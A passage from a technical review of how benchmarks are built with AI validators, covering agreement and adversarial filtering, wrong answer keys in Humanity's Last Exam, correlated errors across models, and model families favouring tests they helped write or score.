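These results could arise simply because some pairs are hard, so that any checker, human or model, is more likely to get the same pairs wrong as the targets. Tang and Qu tested this after the main English and French analysis by having human raters do the flagging.

Human raters also tended to flag harder pairs. Human-supported pairs that one rater flagged were 13.7 points harder for the targets than the rest, and those that a majority of three raters flagged were 21.7 points harder. The main filter's gap was 19.5 points, clearly larger than the gap for one rater but not the gap for three. The forced-choice validators had gaps of 27.5 to 30.4 points, and their panel had a gap of 32.2 points. These were all larger than the gap for three raters, although the difference for GPT-6 Luna could be due to chance.

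So a good part of the effect would probably appear with human validators too, and the models add to it. The evidence that they add to it is weaker in Dutch, where all seven validators flagged harder pairs than a single rater did, but the difference was statistically clear for only one.

Tang and Qu suggest that validators and targets prefer the same sentences because they learned from similar text. Their data show that the errors coincide but don't establish the cause, which other research on shared errors addresses more directly.

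### How far the result applies to safety tests

In the grammar experiment, the validator and the target do almost the same task, since both show which of two sentences they prefer. If they share the same preferences, the filter will almost inevitably remove pairs that the target gets wrong. Some safety benchmarks have a similar overlap, such as SafePyramid, where the validators and the target guardrail both decide whether a conversation breaks a rule. But in V3AST-Bench, a model reviewer rates a written scenario, while the target has to do coding work inside it without causing harm. A reviewer's misjudgment of whether a workflow is realistic may be only weakly related to how a coding agent would behave in it. The 18.9-point result therefore can't be assumed to apply to every kind of safety test.

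Tang and Qu also prompted the validators to go with their first impression and give no explanation. That suits a question about what sounds natural, but safety validators often work through a checklist and cite evidence, which might help them catch more bad labels. Tang and Qu did not test prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

The targets had at most 9 billion parameters and were much weaker than the models that companies now release. The experiment can't show how the bias would change with stronger targets. They might resemble the validators more closely, which would make the bias worse, or they might get nearly all of the flagged pairs right, which would make the bias disappear.

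### Keeping the items that models fail

Adversarial filtering selects in the opposite direction, dropping the items that a chosen model gets right. The 2021 study by Phang and colleagues used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but it is still useful because it repeated the filtering with 18 different models and could therefore separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

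The researchers used an algorithm called AFLite on four tests of language inference and common sense. A partly trained version of the filtering model first turns each item into a list of numbers that represents its content. The algorithm then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data, uses them to predict the answers to the test items, and removes the items that most of them get right. It repeats this until few easy items remain. The first round usually removed more than half of the items.

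Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. On MNLI, where the task is to choose one of three relations between two sentences, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about a third for random guessing.

The ranking of the models also changed a lot, unlike in the grammar experiment. Some of this was probably noise, because scores on the inference tests fell within about ten points of each other, just above chance, where a few items can change a model's rank. But filtering also specifically lowered the rank of the model used to do it. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly every model dropped several places when Phang and colleagues filtered the test with a model built on the same base, and none rose.

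The same penalty appeared when people wrote items to fool RoBERTa-Large. The model scored well below chance on those items, while most other models scored at about chance. A developer whose model helped select the hard items would therefore look worse than its competitors for reasons that have little to do with ability.

Phang and colleagues found that stronger filtering models left inference items whose five human labellers agreed less with one another. The researchers could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

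### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, is a good case for studying that problem because several groups have re-checked its answers, though it measures knowledge and reasoning, not safety. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors submitted questions with answers, and several frontier models tried to answer them. A question went on to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts reached human review.

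This rule lets through difficult questions and also questions with a wrong answer key, since a model that answers one of the latter correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and that the models were marked wrong on nearly all of them. These 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers, more than five times their original share. This share rises as models improve, because fewer questions with correct keys get through.

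Human reviewers could still have removed the bad questions, but they did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes, according to the original preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Few expert-level answers can be verified that quickly.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions (*Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, The Decoder). Scale AI then ran its own check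 and found an error rate of 18%.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-checked all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. More than 668 had correct answers originally, because some of the revised questions needed only a better explanation, which does not affect scores.

The effect on scores is more informative. Correcting the benchmark raised models' accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 points on the text-only questions overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Dividing the first gain by the second suggests that the changed questions made up about a quarter of the test.

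GPT-5.2's accuracy on the changed questions rose from 14% to 52% after the correction, above its 43% on the whole corrected benchmark. All seven models whose scores Zhai and colleagues list showed the same pattern. If the questions had entered the benchmark because they were unusually hard, they should have stayed hard after the correction. Instead they became easier than average, which suggests that many of them were included because the answer key was wrong.

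Zhai and colleagues had frontier models attempt each question eight times and treated conflicts between the models' answers and the key as evidence that the key might be wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers swayed them, the corrected keys would favour models and part of the gain would be spurious. A re-check that uses models can therefore have the same bias as an agreement filter.

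In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. At the same time, the company made similar changes to its own knowledge test, removing questions that had become too easy and revising ambiguous or erroneous ones. Combining the two was sensible because removing easy questions alone would have increased the share of bad ones.

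Selecting questions that models fail is less risky when people can easily check the answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose their starting questions partly because it would be surprising for a frontier model to fail them, but also required that the questions be simple for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Anyone who looked at the picture would notice if the answer key were wrong, while an error in the key for a graduate chemistry question may go unnoticed for months.

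Many safety items are more like the chemistry question, because people need a policy or expert knowledge to decide whether a response is harmful. OpenAI's hateful-content test, for example, counted permitted translations as failures. A builder who kept only the items that a model failed would have kept those translation requests and dropped many correctly graded items.

### Dropping badly written questions

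Builders can also have models look for faults in how a question is written, regardless of whether models answer it correctly. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, tested this on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Its validators checked each question against 19 rules that educators use for exams, such as that the wrong options should be plausible and only one option should be right. They also looked for questions that appear online and options that give the answer away.

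They then ranked ten models before and after dropping the flagged questions. Removing questions that appear online or give the answer away did not change the order. Removing questions that broke two or more writing rules moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. The rank correlation with the full test was then 0.927, compared with 0.986 for random subsets of the same size, where 1 would mean an identical order.

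A shift of two places among ten models is modest, but it happened at the top of the list, where people look when they choose a model. It also shows that model-based filtering does not always leave rankings as stable as they were in the grammar experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that this filter removed so many questions. In seven of the twelve benchmarks, more than 90% of the questions broke at least two rules, so the filter left only a small and perhaps unusual set.

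It is hard to tell whether the new ranking is better. Models scored about 8 points lower on the questions with several writing faults, and Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign that bad writing makes questions misleading. But questions about difficult subjects may also be harder to write cleanly, in which case the filter removes some real difficulty too. To separate these explanations, people would have to judge whether each dropped question was valid, as the raters did for the grammar pairs.

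The validators' accuracy is also a concern. The best one agreed with human annotators on 82% of decisions about whether a question broke a writing rule, but a validator that never flagged anything would have agreed on 74%. On a second set of questions, from student exams, the same model was right 86% of the time, while flagging nothing would have been right 93% of the time. The model did catch faults that flagging nothing would miss, so here too the agreement rate is a poor measure of how well a validator finds errors. Balepur and colleagues advise against relying on their tool alone to fix a benchmark.

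They also ran it on benchmarks that other researchers had already revised, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used knowledge test MMLU with extra wrong options written by a model. Average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, as intended, but the share of questions flagged for having more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one physics question, the official answer is that an element's atomic number changes by zero, and one of the options added as a wrong answer is that it does not change. Some of the added difficulty therefore comes from marking models wrong for a correct answer.

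## Whether validators and tested models make the same mistakes

In the grammar experiment, the valid pairs that validators flagged were also harder for the target models. Other researchers have measured more generally how often language models make the same mistakes. Most of their data come from exam questions, reading tasks and code rather than safety items, so a benchmark builder can reasonably use the results as a starting assumption, but not as an estimate for a particular safety test.

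### Measuring agreement on errors

How often two models give the same answer is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate models agree mainly when both are right. Suppose two models answer four-option questions and err independently. If each is right 95% of the time, they give the same answer to about 90% of the questions. If each is right half the time, they agree on only 33%. This gap comes from accuracy alone, since neither pair has a shared tendency to err.

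Using data from two public leaderboards, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
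|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there gave the same wrong answer more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

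Random choice is a weak baseline for how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. A wrong answer key also inflates this rate, because two models that both give the correct answer are then counted as sharing an error. The rate is useless for yes/no decisions, which most validators make. Two validators that are both wrong about whether an item is valid must have given the same answer, so the rate would always be 100%. For these decisions, we need to know how often the validators are wrong about the same items.

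Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that handles both cases. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. For each question, it is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ averages this over all questions. If only the final answers are available, the chosen option gets a probability of 1. The other term, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If the models put average probabilities $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ on the correct answer and every question has $m$ options, then

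$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}.$$

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and higher values mean that their mistakes overlap more.

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions. Both are right on 70, each is right alone on another 10, and both are wrong on the last 10. They choose the same wrong answer on 6 of those last 10, so they agree on 76 questions and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.76. Each is right 80% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 \approx 0.653$. CAPA is then $0.107/0.347$, or about 0.31. The independent models with 95% accuracy agree more often, on 90% of questions, but their CAPA is 0.

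The same formula applies to validators. If two validators each misjudge 10% of items, including 5% that both misjudge, they agree on 90% of items, compared with 82% if their errors were independent. Their CAPA is 0.44. For yes/no decisions by validators with equal error rates, CAPA equals the correlation $r$ between their errors, which determines how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to.

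### More accurate models err more alike

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how different factors affect how often two models make the same mistake. On Hugging Face, the rate of identical wrong answers rose by 6.6 points when the models had the same developer and by 7.6 points when they had the same base architecture. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by 13.5 points on HELM and 5 points on Hugging Face.

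Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models on two benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the higher their CAPA. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend doesn't arise mainly because strong models have only the hardest questions left to get wrong. The researchers did not establish the cause.

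Benchmark builders tend to choose the most capable models as validators and then test other capable models. This is a problem because pairs of capable models have the most overlap in their errors, relative to how often they err.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether models give higher grades to models similar to themselves. Nine open models graded the free-form answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without seeing an answer key. Models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of the difference in scores was deserved, since the models most similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama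 model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

Kim and colleagues showed how shared errors distort scores by using one model's answers as the answer key and rescoring the other models. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the key contained the same mistake, so models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially those from the same developer. More accurate models scored too low because they lost credit wherever they were right and the key was wrong. A safety benchmark whose labels come from a vote of validators, such as SafePyramid, could have the same problem.

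### Newer models and a different kind of judge

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested recent ones and asked whether a judge with a different design makes different errors. They compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and the language models were fast, cheap ones from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the models graded essays, dialogues and chatbot answers against the same written criteria, and the researchers compared their grades with human ones.

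On each decision model's 84 most confident errors, the three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time and the same wrong answer as the Decider 86.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, the figures would have been about 50% and 48%. This baseline accounts for general habits such as harsh grading, because it is calculated from how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other texts with the same criterion and human grade. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors nearly as often (94.8% and 79.8%).

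Confident errors are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors on the panels with graded scales, repeats exceeded the baseline by 9 to 34 points. The two designs may also be less independent than they look, because the Decider is a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen and some of its training data may carry labels from an OpenAI model. None of the nine test sets was specifically about safety. The closest was HealthBench, which contains chatbot replies to health questions. On that set, the language models repeated 44% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 25%.

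Some of these "errors" may be close calls. Jev made 72 confident errors on texts that several people had graded, and those people disagreed with one another on 62 of them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this reading, because in the studies with more reliable human labels, 13 models agreed with a held-out person on about 89% of clear texts but only 66% of texts that divided other people. So when several models reject the same safety item, the item may be ambiguous.

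But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared mistakes. On Kohli's main set of language-inference questions, a panel of nine models was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent voters with the same error rates would have been. Differences in human disagreement across items explained only about 7% of that shortfall. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72% to 69%. This result comes from only one task, but it is a reason to doubt that written reasoning makes safety validators more independent.

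### Fewer errors or less similar errors

Accurate validators make fewer errors, but their errors are more alike. To see which effect matters more, we can split the rate at which two validators make the same mistake into two parts, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, do. Suppose two validators wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the flawed items, and the correlation between these errors is $\rho$. The share that both accept is

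$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each validator accepts 20% of the flawed items and $\rho$ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each error rate to 15% with the correlation still at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. In this example, a modest improvement in accuracy reduces shared errors more than a sizeable drop in correlation does.

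Gorbett and colleagues saw something similar when 15 open models from five families judged whether claims were true. Most of their figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the shared errors did not fall. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than knowing who made the models.

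Measuring shared errors normally requires human labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute. They gave the models both a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both sentences, they share an error, and no one has to check which sentence is true. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset. It can't catch cases where both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one, because this looks the same as both models being right.

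### Fourteen validators and the minority veto

Shared errors are especially harmful when validators are lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same 14 models check each piece of feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Grading another model's output is normally a judge's task, but it is much like a validator's here because the models had to decide whether model-written text was valid.

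Most of the 14 models accepted at least 96% of the valid feedback but caught at most 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepting only 83.8% of the valid feedback. As in the grammar experiment, missing invalid feedback lowers overall accuracy only slightly, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

All 14 validators also missed the same 26% or so of the invalid feedback. If each had independently caught a fifth of it, all 14 would have missed only about 4%.

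A majority vote rejects an output only when most validators object, and lenient validators rarely object. Jain and colleagues propose a minority veto, which rejects an output once a small number of validators object. A threshold of four objections out of 14 worked best. The table compares that threshold with a majority vote and with the strictest veto, where one objection is enough. The figures for the strictest veto are limits inferred from how often all 14 validators were right or wrong together.

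| Rule | Invalid feedback caught | Valid feedback wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 19.2% | At most about 4.5% |
| Veto by four | 30.9% | 4.5% |
| Veto by one | At most about 74% | Up to about 42% |

The majority vote should reject no more valid feedback than the four-vote veto, because anything that most validators reject also has at least four objections. (Missing votes could cause small exceptions.)

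When most items are valid, even a false rejection rate of 4.5% discards many of them. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, the four-vote veto would remove about 23 of these and about 42 valid pieces. Nearly two thirds of the feedback it removed would be valid, and the share of invalid feedback would fall only from 7.5% to 5.5%.

Jain and colleagues aimed instead to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They chose the four-vote rule because it gave the best estimates, with a largest error of 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted feedback can cancel out in such an estimate. In a benchmark, both kinds of error change which items remain, so the rule that gives the best estimate may not be the best filter. The researchers reduced the largest error to 1.2 points by using human labels to estimate how lenient each validator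 was, but this corrects only the overall estimate and does not identify the bad items.

A veto also does not remove the bias that arises when every validator misreads the same valid items. In the earlier example of 1,000 valid items, every validator misreads the same 120, and each validator has a 20% chance of misreading each of another 400. Letting any one of three validators veto an item would wrongly drop about 315 items, compared with about 162 under a majority vote, and the published score would still be 4.8 points too high.

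### Validators from different developers

Many builders, but not all, try to avoid shared errors by using validators from different companies. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety dataset of images and text, keeps an image label when GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, both OpenAI models, agree on it. Would replacing one of them with another company's model reduce shared errors?

Validators and tested models probably make the same mistakes a little. Chen (2026) compared 15 models from nine developers in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* The table lists Chen's error correlations beside those from Kohli and from Gorbett and colleagues.

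| Study and task | Same developer or family | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, language inference | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mix of knowledge and mathematics | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In every row, models from different developers have less correlated errors than models from the same developer, but the correlation is never close to zero. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharing a model family made more difference on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, where it raised the correlation by 0.11.

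Even these correlations understate how often every model in a panel gets the same problem wrong. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 got the same 17 wrong (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, a few of which might have faulty answer keys.

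Asking one validator repeatedly is a poor substitute for using several. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed a test in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered each hard science question 50 times. On questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller exploratory check, two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance. The evidence for the largest Claude model was unclear.

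However, models do not always make the same mistakes. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models searched computer logs for signs of an intrusion, and most individual false alarms came from only one or two models. When the models read raw logs, no false alarm was shared by three or more. One likely reason is that a log contains many harmless events that a model could flag by mistake, whereas a validator choosing between "valid" and "invalid" can be wrong in only one way. Validators' errors might therefore overlap less if they are asked to list an item's faults instead of answering a yes/no question.

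Models can also err in opposite directions on safety-related material. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on labelling hate speech. Mistral called 60% of the harmless tweets hateful and Qwen called 53% hateful, while Zephyr more often let hateful ones through. A panel that included Zephyr would often disagree, which would at least alert the benchmark's builder. But Mistral and Qwen must have wrongly agreed on at least 13% of the harmless tweets, even if for different reasons, because their error rates add up to 113%.

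The most direct safety data compare target models with one another. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 6,000 prompts. At least one model failed on 509 prompts, but all seven failed on only 18, so most failures were specific to a few models. Still, no model can have failed on more than 509 prompts (8.5%), and if the models failed independently, the expected number of prompts on which all seven fail would be far below one. The target models therefore share some weaknesses, but the data do not show whether a validator would misjudge those 18 prompts.

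## Whether a test favours the model families that helped build it

Models from the same developer (a model family) make slightly more similar mistakes than models from different developers. A benchmark that some models in a family helped build could therefore give the family's other models higher scores than they deserve, an effect called family advantage.

### Writing, filtering and scoring

A family's models can write the items, filter them or score the answers. A model that writes items may choose subjects and phrasings that other models in its family handle well. A model that filters items may drop the ones those models would have failed, and a model that scores answers may score those that resemble its own too highly. Labels can come from the writer or the validators, so a wrong label may reflect the mistakes of either.

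Evidence that a test favours a model family by one of these routes doesn't show that it does so by another. Experiments on scoring change the judge but keep the questions fixed, so they can't show whether the choice of questions was fair. V3AST-Bench has no model judge that could favour related models, but its model reviewer could still have let through more scenarios that suit its own family. Selection can also put a family at a disadvantage, since adversarial filtering tends to lower the scores of the filtering model and related models.

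Family advantage is also easy to mismeasure. Comparing a model's score on items written by its own family with its score on items written by other families can confuse family advantage with differences in item difficulty. If developer A's models write easier items than developer B's, A's models could score higher on their own family's items without any family advantage.

| | Items written by A's models | Items written by B's models |
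|---|---|---|
| Model from A | 80% | 70% |
| Model from B | 75% | 65% |

Both models score 10 points higher on the items from A than on those from B, and the model from A leads by 5 points on both sets. Neither model therefore has an advantage on its own family's items. If it did, its score relative to the other model's would be higher on those items.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar problem in scoring. They had models from four open families choose the better of two answers. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

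### Tests that models write

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, dealt with differences in difficulty by measuring each model against a group. Seven models each wrote a test, and all seven took every test. For a model $M$, let $s_M$ be its accuracy on a test and $\bar{s}$ the average accuracy of the reference models on the same test. The model's self-bias is

$$B(M) = \frac{s_M(\text{own test})}{\bar{s}(\text{own test})} - \frac{s_M(\text{human test})}{\bar{s}(\text{human test})},$$

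where the human test is an established, human-made benchmark of the same skill. If the group averages 60% on both tests, a model that scores 66% on the human test and 72% on its own has a self-bias of $1.2 - 1.1 = 0.1$.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some models had probably seen the human-made questions in training, which raises their relative scores on those questions and makes their self-bias look too small. This doesn't affect the average self-bias, because scores are measured relative to the mean of the same seven models and so average exactly 1 on any test.

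Yuan and colleagues looked for the causes by varying one element at a time. To test style, they had each model reword the human-made questions. To test subject matter, they kept each model's own questions but used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of people to reword and label them. To test wrong labels, they had each model supply the answer key to the human-made questions.

| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
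|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three effects overlap, so their separate sizes add up to more than the total effect. Wrong labels matter most because a model that puts a mistake in the answer key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test. But these results are for a model taking its own test, and the effect could be weaker for a later model from the same developer.

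Yuan and colleagues also tested remedies. The writers pooled their topic lists, reworded one another's questions, and revised their labels after seeing the other models' answers. In mathematics, these steps together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100 (the starting figure differs slightly because this experiment used more reference models). Mixing questions from several writers into one test then lowered it to 0.022. Giving more weight to the writers whose tests agreed best with the pooled results lowered it to 0.014, and the correlation with the human-made benchmark rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

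Mixing test items written by different models reduces self-bias largely because each model wrote only a fraction of the final test. With simple mixing, increasing the number of models from three to seven cut self-bias from 0.031 to 0.008. Weighting models by agreement is riskier, because a model that gets an item right will lose weight if most of the others make the same mistake on it.

Other comparisons of model-written tests give mixed results, and most of them don't separate advantage from difficulty:

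- In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), which tests agents, GPT-5 scored 0.951 and 0.882 at retrieving relevant information from data that two GPT models had written, but 0.564 on data from a Claude model. The comparison covers only GPT-5, so the Claude data may simply have been harder. On completing the whole task, GPT-5's success rates were 30.2% and 51.9% on the GPT data and 26.4% on the Claude data. With 53 samples per writer, the gap between 30.2% and 26.4% is two samples.
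- *SemVerBench* (2026), a test about software version rules, found no significant advantage for any model on its own family's items. Gemini did worse on its own, with 70.0% against 83.9% on items from other families' models.
- *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), another test for agents, found an average own-family advantage of only 0.5 points. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest, while MiniMax-M3 did 19 points worse on its own. Without its own family's tasks, GLM-5.1 would have been level with the third-placed model instead of clearly ahead of it.
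- Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, collected about 15,000 usable questions from models of several families and found mostly modest family effects. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) found almost none for four families that wrote text-anomaly puzzles.

An average near zero is therefore weak evidence that a particular model's rank is right. In the two-developer example above, the apparent advantages are +10 and −10, which average zero. Large gaps in both directions can come from real advantages, differences in difficulty, or both.

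### Writing and scoring in the same experiment

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied the writing of machine translation tests separately from the scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three translated every text. The main experiment used translation from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English. The researchers chose languages with relatively little training data because the models translate widely used languages almost perfectly, which leaves little room for bias to appear.

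The researchers ranked the models on each text by quality score. A model's bias is its average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks. Rank 1 is best, so a negative bias means the model does better on its own benchmark. The researchers used a separate translation metric to score the results when models only wrote the texts, and an existing collection of human-written texts when models only scored.

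| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Scores the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models did both jobs, each ranked itself first on average, so each of the three translation benchmarks had a different winner.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and scoring a test compound, because models that did both showed more bias than when they only wrote. That comparison shows that scoring adds to the bias from writing, but not that writing adds to the bias from scoring. For Gemini and GPT, scoring alone produced more bias than doing both. The texts differed, so the two conditions aren't strictly comparable, but the figures suggest that scoring was the larger problem here.

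Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics. About 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating the same phrase, while none of Claude's did. To test whether this sameness contributed to the bias, Xu and colleagues compared each model's 50 most repetitive texts with its 50 most varied ones. When the separate metric did the scoring, the bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT and from −0.21 to +0.05 for Claude. When the models also did the scoring, using varied texts didn't remove the bias, which shrank from −0.40 to −0.25 for Gemini and only from −0.69 to −0.60 for Claude, with no clear difference for GPT.

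A repeat of the experiment used open-ended chat prompts, again with each model both writing and scoring. For Gemini and Claude, the bias was close to zero in English and Korean but reached −0.39 and −0.18, respectively, in Bemba. GPT's bias was about −0.2 in all three languages, so the general pattern of small bias in widely used languages did not hold for every model. Many safety benchmarks are in English, where models write more varied text, so the writing effect may be smaller on those benchmarks than in the translation experiment.

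### Filtering leaves a family mark

Experiments that isolate filtering are rarer. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar in 30 languages, includes a good one. Linguists wrote sentences with and without errors, and a sentence qualified only if it was misjudged by at least two of five models, which came from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Because this filtering is adversarial, any family effect should lower the scores of models from those five families.

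To measure the effect, the team took one family at a time and kept only the sentences that at least two of the other four models had got wrong, since these would have qualified for the test without that family. The team then rescored every model and checked whether that family's scores improved more than the other models' scores. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance, and the best model scored 0.36 on the full test.

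Meta's models gained 0.11 more than the field, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 more. The xAI result is especially informative because xAI's filtering model was not on the leaderboard, so the whole effect came from other xAI models that had played no part in choosing the sentences. Google's models gained only 0.02, and OpenAI's lost 0.01 relative to the field. OpenAI's filtering model was GPT-4o, which is fairly old and may have had less in common with the newer GPT models on the leaderboard.

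An agreement filter could instead favour the model families that did the filtering, but Burkert and colleagues did not test one. Their method is still useful for safety benchmarks because it needs only a record of how each model voted on each item.

A filter can also look more successful than it is when the model used for filtering also checks the result. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) screened legal multiple-choice questions to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone. Afterwards, the screening model got 20.4% right without seeing the question, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its score was this low partly because the filter kept questions that it had tended to fail. As the title indicates, other models could still exploit the options.

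### A Japanese medical-safety benchmark

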